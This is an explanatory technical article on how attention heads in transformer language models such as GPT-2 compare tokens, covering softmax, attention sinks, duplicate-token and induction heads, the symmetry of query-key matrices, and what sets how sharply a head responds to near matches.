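# How attention heads in language models respond to similar tokens

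## How an attention head weighs earlier tokens

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most of today's language models. At each point in a text, the head compares the current word with the words before it, gives each of them a share of its attention, and copies information from them in proportion to those shares. The comparison is arithmetic on lists of numbers, so its result is a matter of degree, and a word that only resembles the one a head normally responds to can also draw some attention. How much it draws varies from head to head. The fullest measurements come from GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny compared with current models, and researchers use it largely because they can examine every head in it.

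### Tokens, vectors and layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and a word's leading space is usually part of its token. The same word may therefore reach the model as different tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that a less common name such as "Ralph" may be one token after a space but split into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph.

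Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers learned in training. GPT-2 adds to it another learned vector, which depends only on the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for every position. Each layer reads this total and adds its result to it. A head in the first layer therefore works on little more than the token and its position, while a head in a later layer reads vectors that already carry information from other tokens.

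GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpretability in the Wild*, their study of how the model keeps track of names, that only the heads move information between positions. Researchers count layers and heads from zero, so L0H5 is head 5 in layer 0 and L11H11 is the last of the model's 144 heads. Vectors inside a head have 64 numbers each, a twelfth of the 768 they have outside it.

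### Dot product and cosine similarity

Heads compare two vectors by taking their dot product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. The dot product of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The dot product of (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0.

The dot product grows with the lengths of the vectors as well as with their agreement in direction. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) raises its dot product with (4, 3) from 24 to 48, although neither vector changes direction. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing the dot product by both lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96, and it stays at 0.96 after the doubling. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular, and −1 means opposite. The same arithmetic works for vectors of 64 or 768 numbers.

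### One head, step by step

*The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026), a study of heads that respond to repeated words, uses the sentence "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". At the second "doctor", a head in GPT-2 goes through the following steps.

1. Layer normalisation prepares the vectors from the residual stream. It subtracts from each vector the mean of its 768 numbers, divides by a measure of their spread, and applies a learned rescaling. Before that rescaling all the vectors have the same length, so they differ only in direction.
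2. The head multiplies the vector at the second "doctor" by a learned matrix and adds a learned constant, or bias. The result is the query, a vector of 64 numbers.
3. With a different matrix and bias, the head turns the vector at every position into a key, also of 64 numbers. (The query and key weights always act together as one query-key matrix, which fixes what counts as similar for that head.)
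4. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by 8, is the score for that pair of tokens. The 8 is the square root of the head's width, 64, and the division keeps scores from growing just because the vectors have many entries.
5. A causal mask removes the scores of all later tokens. GPT-2 learned to predict the next token, so a position may draw on itself and on what came before it, and "prescribed" and "medicine" get no weight here.
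6. Softmax, a function described below, turns the remaining scores into attention weights.
7. A third matrix, again with a bias, has meanwhile turned every position's vector into a value of 64 numbers. The head adds up the values, each multiplied by its attention weight. An output matrix stretches the total back to 768 numbers, and the model adds these to the residual stream at the second "doctor".

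The twelve heads of a layer do this in parallel, and each adds its own result. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's queries and keys determine where information comes from, while its value and output matrices separately determine what information the head moves. A head can therefore attend heavily to a token and still copy almost nothing from it, which matters for the attention sink.

### Competition for attention

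Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

weight of token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all permitted tokens

Suppose the head at the second "doctor" computes the scores below for four earlier tokens, and all other scores are negligible. The numbers are invented.

| Earlier token | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Weight if "doctor" scored 0 |
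|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| doctor | 4 | 54.60 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| examined | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| patient | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The weights in each column sum to one, apart from rounding. A higher score always gives a higher weight, but the exponential turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. "Doctor" scores two points higher than "The", so its weight is e², or about 7.4, times as large.

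Because the total is fixed, a token's weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. If the text contained another "doctor" with a score of 4, each of the two would get 0.45, and the first would lose almost half of its weight even though its own score hadn't changed. A low weight may therefore come from a poor match or from another token with a high score, and anyone using attention weights to measure similarity has to account for this.

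In the last column, where there is no match, the weight on "The" rises from 0.11 to 0.61, again with no change in its score. A head can't attend to nothing, even if every token scores badly, because softmax responds only to differences between scores. Subtracting ten points from all four scores, for example, leaves every weight unchanged.

### The attention sink

In trained models, the surplus attention tends to gather on one token that has little bearing on the text, usually the first. This token is called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the observation to 2019, when other researchers described it as "null attention". The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) links the pattern to the rule that a query's attention weights must sum to one, even when no key is relevant.

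Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, drawn from ordinary prose, mathematics problems and computer code. On average, tokens in the second half of an input gave 56.3% of their attention to the first position. This average excludes the first three layers and the last one, where sinks are weaker, so it does not apply to heads such as L0H5. In Llama 405B, a much larger model from Meta, Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the first token.

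In GPT-2 the sink arises because the query bias, which is the same at every position, lines up with the key at the first position. Nearly any token therefore gives the first position a high score. The sink depends on the position and hardly at all on the word there. When Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced the first position's vector with the second's, attention to the first position fell from 0.563 to 0.017. Erasing the embedding of the word there barely changed it (0.561).

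Attention to the sink does little, because the value vector there is small. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and attends to the first token otherwise. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the apostrophe's is the largest and the first token's is the smallest. The share of attention that does not go to the sink therefore scales the head's output, an interpretation that *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) expresses in equations.

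*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax model needs a sink for at least one kind of task. The task is to output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this with almost no error must put nearly all its attention on the first token wherever the trigger is absent. A model can do the task without a sink if it replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the attention weights to add up to a fixed total. For deeper softmax models, the paper proves only that some layer must have a sink at some position. The task is artificial, but it is close to what the apostrophe head does, and to what a repeat detector has to do on the many tokens that don't repeat an earlier one.

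Barbero and colleagues favour another explanation, which is compatible with the proof. They argue that sinks slow the blending of tokens, which would otherwise make the vectors in a deep model too similar to be useful. Engineers have also tried adding a learned score to the softmax that belongs to no token, so that heads can put surplus attention there. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that this extra score absorbed much of the surplus in some heads, while the first token remained the sink in others. The developers left the score out of their final design.

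### Three kinds of head

Some heads have attention patterns regular enough to name. Wang and colleagues used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The second "John" is a good place to compare three such heads.

A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token, here from the second "John" to the first. According to the blog post *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2*, L0H1's attention to a repeated token falls exponentially with the distance between the two occurrences.

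A previous-token head attends from each token to the one directly before it, whatever that token is. It attends from the second "John" to the comma and from "went" to the first "John".

An induction head attends from the second "John" to "went", the token that followed the first "John", and makes "went" more likely as the next word. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to the vector at "went" the information that "John" came before it. The query from the second "John" then matches the key at "went". *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) describes this circuit as matching tokens by identity, regardless of meaning.

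The usual test for all three is a string of random tokens, repeated once, which a model cannot predict from ordinary patterns of language. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on such strings: they must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise its probability. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a string of 100 random tokens, repeated once, and found L0H1 and L3H0 among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy. They did not check whether the query-key matrix of these heads acts as a "collision detector" for identical tokens, and the random strings cannot settle that. Tokens drawn at random are seldom similar, so the test shows that a head responds to exact repeats but gives little evidence of how it responds to near repeats.

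Balogh's sentences test whether a head that detects repeated words also responds to similar ones. They come in sets of three, in which one sentence repeats a content word, one repeats none, and one has a synonym in place of the repeat. In the version with "doctor" twice, L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11 give the first "doctor" between 0.45 and 0.48 of their attention, averaged over 100 sentences of this type. The synonym version reads "The doctor examined the patient and the physician prescribed medicine". A strict repeat detector would treat "physician" like any other new word, because it doesn't appear earlier in the sentence. But the embeddings of "doctor" and "physician" have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, and a score based on a dot product can be lower for a synonym than for a repeat without falling to zero.

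## What counts as similar to a head

A head's query-key matrix determines which features of two tokens' vectors the head compares, and therefore how much lower a synonym scores than a repeated token. The matrix can make a head respond most to tokens that resemble the current one, but it can also link tokens that have little in common, such as a verb and the pronoun before it.

### The query-key matrix

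Write x for the vector at the current token and y for the vector at an earlier one, both after layer normalisation. If Q and K are the head's query and key matrices, the query is Qx and the key is Ky. Leaving out GPT-2's biases for the moment, the score is

score = (Qx) · (Ky) / 8 = xᵀWy, with W = QᵀK / 8

The raised T means that rows and columns are swapped. W is the query-key matrix, which has 768 rows and 768 columns in GPT-2 small. The number in row i and column j sets how strongly entry i of x and entry j of y jointly raise or lower the score. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) point out in *The underlying structures of self-attention* that models keep Q and K separate only to save computation, since W alone would give the same scores.

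Since every comparison passes through queries and keys of 64 numbers, at least 704 of the 768 directions in which y can vary have no effect on the score. The head gives the same score to two tokens that differ only in those directions. Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, illustrate the limit with vectors of three numbers and length 1, whose cosine similarity is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃. A head limited to two products can at best compute x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, or a rotated version of it, and so ignores one axis. If the ignored axis is the third, the vector (0, 0, 1) scores 0 against every vector, including itself.

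### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A:

S = (W + Wᵀ) / 2 and A = (W − Wᵀ) / 2

The symmetric part S gives two vectors the same score in either order, while the antisymmetric part A reverses the score's sign when they are swapped, so xᵀAy = −yᵀAx. When y equals x, this becomes xᵀAx = −xᵀAx, so xᵀAx must be zero. Therefore xᵀWx = xᵀSx, which means a head's score for an identical vector comes entirely from the symmetric part. The antisymmetric part still affects how much attention the repeat gets, because it changes the scores of the competing tokens.

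If a matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), its symmetric part has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and its antisymmetric part has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

| Current token | Earlier token | From S | From A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the current token is (1, 0), this head scores (0, 1) higher than an exact repeat. When the current token is (0, 1), it gives (1, 0) the lowest score of any pair. The matrix encodes a directed relation, in which one kind of token attends to another but not the other way round.

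Real heads show both patterns. McCormick's *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections* multiplied word embeddings by the query-key matrices of BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, and listed the vocabulary entries closest in direction to each result. For one head in the first layer, "dog" gave "hot", "watch" and "guard", which can all come right before it. For a head in the third layer, "couch" gave "couch" and "sofa". These examples are hand-picked from lists with many entries that make no obvious sense. The third-layer result also relies on input embeddings, which the head never receives in that form.

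*Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) applies the same split to models that process images and text. It treats S as capturing mutual similarity of content and A as capturing direction. A does capture direction, but S captures mutual similarity only under a further condition.

### When the matrix measures similarity

A symmetric matrix can give a vector a lower score with itself than with an unrelated vector. For example, the matrix with 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere gives (0, 1) a score of −1 with itself and 0 with the unrelated vector (1, 0). A head with this matrix would steer attention away from repeats of a token represented by (0, 1).

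The −1 is an eigenvalue. Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions along which it only stretches, shrinks or flips a vector, and the factors are its eigenvalues. A vector's score against itself is the sum of its squared components along these directions, each multiplied by the eigenvalue for that direction. Positive eigenvalues therefore raise the score of an exact repeat, and negative ones lower it.

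If W is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, it equals MᵀM for some matrix M. The score is then (Mx) · (My), an ordinary dot product of two vectors that have gone through the same transformation. Only in this case is W a similarity measure in the strict sense. (Multiplying W by a constant changes the head's sharpness but not the order in which it ranks tokens.)

Trained heads don't meet this condition. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, examined 9,512 heads in 14 language models, including GPT-2 small, and found that the symmetric part of every one has exactly as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In GPT-2 small that means 64 of each, with the other 640 equal to zero. O'Desky also proves that this balance follows from having separate query and key matrices, provided that no row of the two is a combination of the others, which is true of almost all matrices.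 An identity shows where the two halves come from:

(Qx) · (Kx) = ¼ |Qx + Kx|² − ¼ |Qx − Kx|²

The first term contributes 64 squares with a plus sign, and the second contributes 64 with a minus sign. All heads have negative eigenvalues, so at most the size of these eigenvalues can explain why one GPT-2 head is "self-suppressing". This counts against a suggestion by another researcher, Migliarini, that their presence explains it.

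The relative size of the positive and negative eigenvalues varies between heads. By O'Desky's classification, the positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones in 36.8% of GPT-2 small's heads, the negative ones outweigh the positive in 29.2%, and the two nearly balance in the rest. Across all 14 models, the positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones in 57.4% of heads, and the negative ones outweigh the positive in 14.1%.

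The identity also shows that a head can detect repeats by giving each token nearly the same query and key, since the second term is then close to zero and a repeated token gets a high score. This only has to hold for vectors that occur in practice, so a head can work as a similarity measure on real tokens even if it fails the strict test on vectors that no text produces.

### When an identical token doesn't win

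Even a plain dot product, where W is the identity matrix, doesn't always give the identical token the highest score. For x = (1, 0), a repeat of x scores 1, but the vector (2, 1) scores 2 because it is longer, even though it points 27 degrees away from x. Layer normalisation doesn't prevent this, because the learned rescaling and the key matrix make the lengths unequal again.

Some keys can't outscore all the others, whatever the query. Williams (2024) takes this idea from earlier work on how language models choose their output words and applies it to attention in *Stolen Attention in Transformers*, a master's thesis at Northwestern University. If a key is a weighted average of other keys, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so at least one of them scores as high or higher. Take the keys (2, 0) and (0, 2) and their midpoint (1, 1). The query (1, 1) points in the same direction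 as the midpoint, but all three keys score 2. Any query that gives the two outer keys different scores puts one of them above the midpoint. Only keys at the corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the keys, can outscore all the others. Any other key gets at most half of the attention.

Williams trained four small models on Wikipedia text and then on elementary science questions. The models had different numbers of heads, and so keys of different lengths. Computing the hull was practical only for keys of 4 and 8 numbers. In a typical head with 4 numbers per key, some keys lay inside the hull for every question. With 8 numbers per key, many questions had only corner keys. Tokens also tended to reach higher attention weights when their keys were corners.

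The effect is unlikely to matter for short texts in GPT-2. Its keys have 64 numbers each, so in a text of up to 65 tokens, such as the sentence about the doctor, all the keys will normally be corners. In longer texts, some keys could lie inside the hull, but the drop between 4 and 8 numbers suggests that few would.

Williams also trained a variant of the 8-number model that scores a key by its negative squared distance from the query:

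−|q − k|² = 2 q · k − |q|² − |k|²

The term |q|² is the same for every key and cancels in the softmax, so this is equivalent to a dot product with a penalty on long keys. In the example above, the repeat would score 0 and (2, 1) would score −2. Accuracy on the science questions rose from 35.2% to 40.4%, but the loss on Wikipedia text did not improve. The gain is 26 of 500 questions in a single run of each model, so it may be partly due to chance.

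### Symmetry in trained models

How symmetric W becomes depends on what the model learns to predict. Saponati and colleagues derive that whenever token j helps to predict token i, training adds to W a multiple of xᵢxⱼᵀ, the table of products of each entry of xᵢ with each entry of xⱼ.

An encoder such as BERT predicts missing words from the words on both sides. Token j helps predict token i, and elsewhere in training i helps predict j. The updates xᵢxⱼᵀ and xⱼxᵢᵀ therefore come in pairs of roughly equal weight, and their sum is symmetric. A decoder such as GPT-2 predicts each token from the ones before it, so the second update is missing. Saponati and colleagues prove that unusually large columns should then outnumber unusually large rows. A large column means that a single entry of the earlier token's vector strongly affects the score, regardless of the current token. Their derivation leaves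 out the softmax, so it is a guide to what training should do rather than a full account.

To test the prediction they define two scores:

- The symmetry score is the squared size of S minus that of A, divided by the squared size of W, up to a constant factor. It is positive for a mostly symmetric matrix, negative for a mostly antisymmetric one, and about zero for a random one.
- The directionality score adds up the lengths of all unusually long rows, subtracts the same total for the columns, and divides by the sum of the two totals. Its distance from zero shows how lopsided the matrix is.

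Across BERT, GPT, Llama 3, Mistral and many other models, encoders were more symmetric and decoders more directional. The same difference appeared when the team trained 12-layer models of both kinds from scratch. The trained decoders had hardly any symmetry, and their middle layers were strongly antisymmetric.

A decoder could still have heads that match identical tokens, because Saponati and colleagues computed only one matrix per layer, the sum of the matrices of all its heads. A perfectly symmetric head, which is ideal for detecting repeats, would barely raise the symmetric share of that sum. Suppose that a layer has twelve heads with unrelated matrices of equal size, eleven of them split evenly between S and A and one perfectly symmetric. The symmetric part then makes up (11 × ½ + 1) / 12, or 54%, of the layer's squared size, compared with 50% for random matrices.

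O'Desky's figures for single heads differ from the layer totals. In each of the 14 decoder models, between 76% and 99% of the heads were more symmetric than random matrices would be, and some heads were almost entirely symmetric. These figures show that a layer's total is a poor guide to the symmetry of its heads. They are still consistent with the comparison with encoders, which may be even more symmetric.

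Neither result settles the question for L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11. O'Desky's percentages pool repeat detectors with all other heads, and Balogh chose these three by their attention patterns, without analysing their weights. A high symmetry score would not show that a head detects repeats, since a symmetric head with large negative eigenvalues gives repeats low scores. A direct test would compute tᵀWt for many token vectors t and compare each result with the same token's scores against other tokens.

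### Three measures of similarity

Plotting a head's attention against similarity requires choosing a measure of similarity. The three obvious candidates can rank the same pairs of tokens differently.

| Measure | What it compares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of input embeddings | Two entries in the vocabulary | Position, context and the head's own matrix |
| Cosine similarity of the vectors that reach a layer | Two tokens in a particular text | The head's own matrix |
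| The head's score | The same two vectors, compared through W | The scores of competing tokens |

The first measure is the most convenient, because it gives each pair of tokens one number that holds for every text and every head. Balogh uses it throughout. He considers it nearly equivalent to the head's own comparison in layer 0 but only a proxy for it in layer 3. Even in layer 0 the two may not be equivalent, because W discards most directions and weights the rest unequally.

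Cosine similarity between embeddings is also an unreliable measure of similarity in meaning. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings at its output, where the dot product of the final vector with a token's embedding determines how likely that token is to come next. Tokens with similar embeddings therefore get similar probabilities, and training can bring together any tokens that fit the same places in a text. "Chapter" and "sections", for example, belong in the same kinds of passages, although they are not synonyms and differ in number. True synonyms such as "doctor" and "physician" need not be close, and those in Balogh's material average a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.5. A token with a similarity of 0.8 or 0.9 is often not a synonym, and may be another form of the same word.

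A direction that all vectors share can inflate cosine similarity further. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each vector inside a model into four parts: the average over all texts and positions, which every vector shares, a part for the position, a part for the text as a whole, and a remainder. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular, but adding a common part (0, 0, 2) to both raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.8. A part that all keys share doesn't change the attention weights, because it adds the same amount to every score and softmax cancels it out. A part that all queries share can change the weights, because it raises the scores of certain earlier tokens relative to others, whatever the current token is.

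Word frequency can also make the measures disagree. Williams cites a study of LSTMs, an older type of language model, in which frequent words had longer output embeddings on average. Cosine similarity ignores differences in length. If a transformer's input embeddings differ in this way, the differences matter even after layer normalisation, because a longer token embedding makes up a larger share of its sum with the position embedding.

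### Position in the score

Two occurrences of "doctor" don't give a head in GPT-2 two identical vectors, because each also contains a position embedding. Let the current vector be t + p, a token part plus a position part, and the earlier vector u + r. Apart from layer normalisation, the score has four terms, as O'Desky sets out:

(t + p)ᵀW(u + r) = tᵀWu + tᵀWr + pᵀWu + pᵀWr

For an exact repeat, u equals t, so the first term depends only on the symmetric part of W. The second and third terms mix token and position, and the last depends only on position. The same word can therefore score differently at different positions, which is consistent with L0H1 attending less to tokens that are farther away.

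Position has a large influence in GPT-2. On web text, Song and Zhong measured the relative size of the position part as 0.84, averaged over the layers, compared with 0.14 in Meta's Llama 2. The position part and the part for the text as a whole are nearly perpendicular in GPT-2, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.05, so a head can respond to one without the other. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position parts alone give the current position the highest score at over 80% of positions. Neighbouring positions have similar vectors, so position alone makes these heads favour nearby tokens.

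Llama and many other recent models use rotary encoding instead of adding a position embedding. Rotary encoding rotates the query relative to the key by an angle that grows with the distance between the tokens. If a query and a key are both (1, 0) and the rotation is 30 degrees per token, their dot product is 0.87 at a distance of one token, 0 at three tokens and −1 at six. Actual heads rotate many pairs of numbers at different speeds, from one radian (57 degrees) per token down to almost zero, so the total changes less abruptly. Such a head still has, in effect, a different query-key matrix for every distance, so the score for two tokens depends on how far apart they are. The BLOOM models use another scheme, ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance and leaves the comparison of content unchanged.

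GPT-2's biases add two more terms. The key bias shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change the attention weights. The query bias produces the attention sink.

### What earlier layers change

In GPT-2, the average length of the vectors in the residual stream grows more than a hundredfold from the first layer to the last. Song and Zhong found that the vectors after the first layer, which L1H11 works on, are nearly perpendicular to the input embeddings.

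That alone does not prove that different tokens have become similar. If a layer rotated all vectors together, every new vector could be perpendicular to its old version while all cosine similarities between tokens stayed the same. But the first layer also mixes in information from the surrounding text, so the second "doctor" in a sentence differs from the first by more than its position. The cosine similarity of input embeddings is therefore a rougher measure for L1H11 than for L0H1 and L0H5, and differences between the heads' response profiles may partly reflect the measure.

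### Finding the features a head compares

Several methods published in 2026 go beyond a single number for similarity and look for the particular features that produce a high score. One starts from the singular value decomposition, which rewrites the score as a sum of at most 64 terms in GPT-2:

xᵀWy = σ₁(x · u₁)(v₁ · y) + σ₂(x · u₂)(v₂ · y) + …

Each term is the product of the amount of one feature (direction u) in the current token, the amount of one feature (direction v) in the earlier token, and a strength σ. The term raises the attention score when both features are present. The directions u and v can represent the same feature, shared by both tokens, or two different features that the term links, as in "dog" and "guard".

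Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use these terms to explain why a head attends to a given token. They first absorb biases and rotary encoding into the token vectors, so that each head has one matrix. Then they split each vector into the contributions of the embedding and every earlier head and MLP, and measure each contribution along each direction. Finally, they remove the most influential pieces one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. Most of the signals they find this way lie along a single direction.

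To see whether the signals mean anything, the researchers had a language model describe each one from texts where it was strong, then tested whether the description fitted such texts better than random ones. It did for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Google's Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, because a description only has to do reliably better than chance. All the signals come from one task, in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something.

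In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) first choose a feature. They average the products of queries and keys that match on that feature, do the same for queries and keys that don't, and subtract one average from the other. The difference shows the directions in which the head compares the feature. In small attention heads trained on artificial data with known features, the method found the right number of directions as long as the features together needed fewer dimensions than the head had.

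Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B attend to the items on a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Each of five categories corresponded to one direction. Exchanging the keys' components in this five-dimensional space, for instance between a fruit and an animal, moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other. Other heads find the box that holds a named object. They compare the object's place in the order of mention, using two or three dimensions, and the identity of the word, using nine or ten. Exchanging both sets of components moved most of the attention to another box, while exchanging only one moved less. A single head can therefore use several kinds of similarity at once. The method finds only features that a researcher thinks to test, and part of the score remained unexplained.

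A third approach splits a model's weights into simple pieces instead of treating each head as a unit. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* for a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, and only a few of the pieces matter for any given input. In the attention layers, most pieces span several heads, and a query piece and a key piece together produce a comparison. For example, one query piece is active on linking verbs such as "is", and combined with a key piece, it detects when such a verb follows the word "it". This is a directed relation between two quite different tokens. If larger models are organized in the same way, the matrix of one head may hold only part of a comparison, or parts of several.

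## The response profile and what sets its width

A head's response profile is the curve of its attention to an earlier token against that token's similarity to the current one. Its width is how far similarity can fall before the attention drops to half of what an exact repeat would get. Both follow from simple formulas if the score depends on similarity alone:

score = β · c

Here c is the cosine similarity of the query and the key, and β is the head's sharpness. In this idealised head, a token and its exact repeat produce a query and a key that point in the same direction, so the repeat has c = 1 and scores β. An unrelated token has c = 0 and scores 0. The formula leaves out position, differences in key length, and the directed relations that many query-key matrices encode. Curves measured in real heads, such as Balogh's for GPT-2, may differ from it for any of these reasons.

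### A near match beside an exact repeat

Suppose the current token is "doctor", and both "doctor" and "physician" come earlier in the text. Softmax divides their exponentials by the same total, so the ratio of their weights doesn't depend on any other token:

weight of near match / weight of exact repeat = exp(βc) / exp(β) = exp(−β(1 − c))

The ratio reaches one half when 1 − c = ln 2 / β, or about 0.69 / β. At β = 10, attention halves when similarity falls by 0.069, which corresponds to an angle of about 21 degrees between the two vectors. At β = 25, it halves when similarity falls by 0.028, or about 14 degrees.

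"Physician", with a similarity of about 0.5, would get 0.7% of the repeat's weight at β = 10 and less than 0.001% at β = 25. But near matches add up, and at β = 10 about 150 tokens with a similarity of 0.5 would together get as much weight as the repeat.

### A near match on its own

If "physician" is in the text but no earlier "doctor" is, the near match competes only with the remaining tokens. Its weight is

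weight = e^(βc) / (e^(βc) + Z)

where Z is the sum of exp(score) over all the other tokens, including any attention sink. Plotted against c, this is an S-shaped curve. It passes through one half at c = ln(Z) / β, so its midpoint depends on the other tokens as well as on the head. The steepness depends only on β: the weight climbs from 10% to 90% while c rises by 4.4 / β.

The table applies the formula to a head with β = 12 in three contexts. The last column gives the width, ln(2 + e^β / Z) / β, which we get by setting the weight to half the weight of an exact repeat.

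| Z | Midpoint | Weight at c = 0.5 | Weight of an exact repeat | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.96 | 0.004 | 0.62 | 0.11 |

All three rows describe the same head, and only the competition, Z, changes. With Z = 10, the head hardly distinguishes a synonym from a repeat. With Z = 100,000, it gives the synonym almost no attention, although a repeat would still get most of it. The width therefore depends on the context as well as the head. As Z grows, the width shrinks towards ln 2 / β, here 0.058, which is also the width when an exact repeat is present.

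Unrelated tokens that score exactly 0 contribute 1 each, so Z = 10 and Z = 1,000 would mean 10 and 1,000 of them. In practice their cosines scatter around zero, and because of the exponential, positive cosines raise the total more than negative ones lower it. For random directions in 64 dimensions and β = 12, the average contribution is about 3. A single token with a score of 11.5 contributes about 100,000, so a strong attention sink could produce the last row of the table even in a ten-word sentence.

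In GPT-2 small, sinks are weaker in the first three layers, which contain L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11. Other things being equal, a weak sink gives these heads wider profiles than they would have later in the model. The number of tokens matters too. A test that keeps adding words to a text, such as Balogh's test of Bloom filter capacity, creates more chances for a false match but also raises Z, which lowers the weight of each possible match.

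### What sets the sharpness

A dot product is the cosine similarity multiplied by the lengths of both vectors. After division by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key, the sharpness is

β = |q| |k| / √d

In GPT-2, where √d is 8, a β of 12 requires query and key lengths whose product is 96, for example about 9.8 each. Since keys differ in length, each earlier token has its own β. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) reports that an index of how far key length is concentrated in particular tokens stays near 1.5 in 16 models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Key lengths are thus regularly unequal in these models, so using one β per head is an approximation.

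Layer normalisation largely fixes the length of the vectors that a head receives, so training can change the lengths of the head's queries and keys only through its weights. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores is at most twice the product of four numbers: the lengths of the longest input vectors on the query and key sides, and the most that the query and key matrices can each stretch a vector. A head therefore needs large weights to become sharp.

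Some models remove the lengths from the score. They divide each query and key by its own length, so that only the cosine remains, and multiply it by a learned scale, which is then β itself. The scale is essential because, without it, scores would run from −1 to 1, and an exact repeat would get only e (about 2.7) times the weight of an unrelated token. In the English–Vietnamese translation test in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020), a model without the scale scored 24.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Models that kept the scale but lacked one of two other normalisation steps scored 31.6 and 32.6.

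### Attention as a memory

An early set of estimates for β came from comparing attention with a model of human memory. Pentti Kanerva published the model, sparse distributed memory, in 1988 as a way to find the stored pattern that best matches a noisy cue. Bricken and Pehlevan showed in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) that the model's reading rule is nearly the same as softmax attention.

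In Kanerva's model, patterns and neurons both have n-bit addresses. To store a pattern, the memory writes it to every neuron whose address differs from the pattern's in at most r bits. To read, it averages the contents of all neurons within r bits of the cue. Each pattern's weight in this average is proportional to the number of neurons within r bits of both the pattern and the cue. This overlap shrinks almost exponentially as the distance between cue and pattern grows. The distance in bits corresponds to n(1 − c) / 2, where c is the cosine similarity of the corresponding continuous vectors, so the overlap is roughly proportional to exp(βc).

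The radius r determines β. A small radius gives a large β and a narrow profile, which keeps many stored patterns apart. Increasing the radius widens the profile, so the memory can find the right pattern from a noisier cue. For 64-bit addresses, the memory holds the most patterns at a radius of 5 bits, equivalent to a β of 35.5, and tolerates the noisiest cues at a radius of 15 bits. These figures assume random patterns, so they are only a rough guide to what a language model should learn.

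Bricken and Pehlevan compared them with the scales that models with normalised queries and keys had learned on five translation tasks. All of these lay between 10 and 25, below the value for maximum storage and in the range that suits noisy cues. (A later image model, described in *TaylorShift* (2024), learned scales from 10 to 80, but it replaces the exponential with a polynomial, so the same β gives a different curve.)

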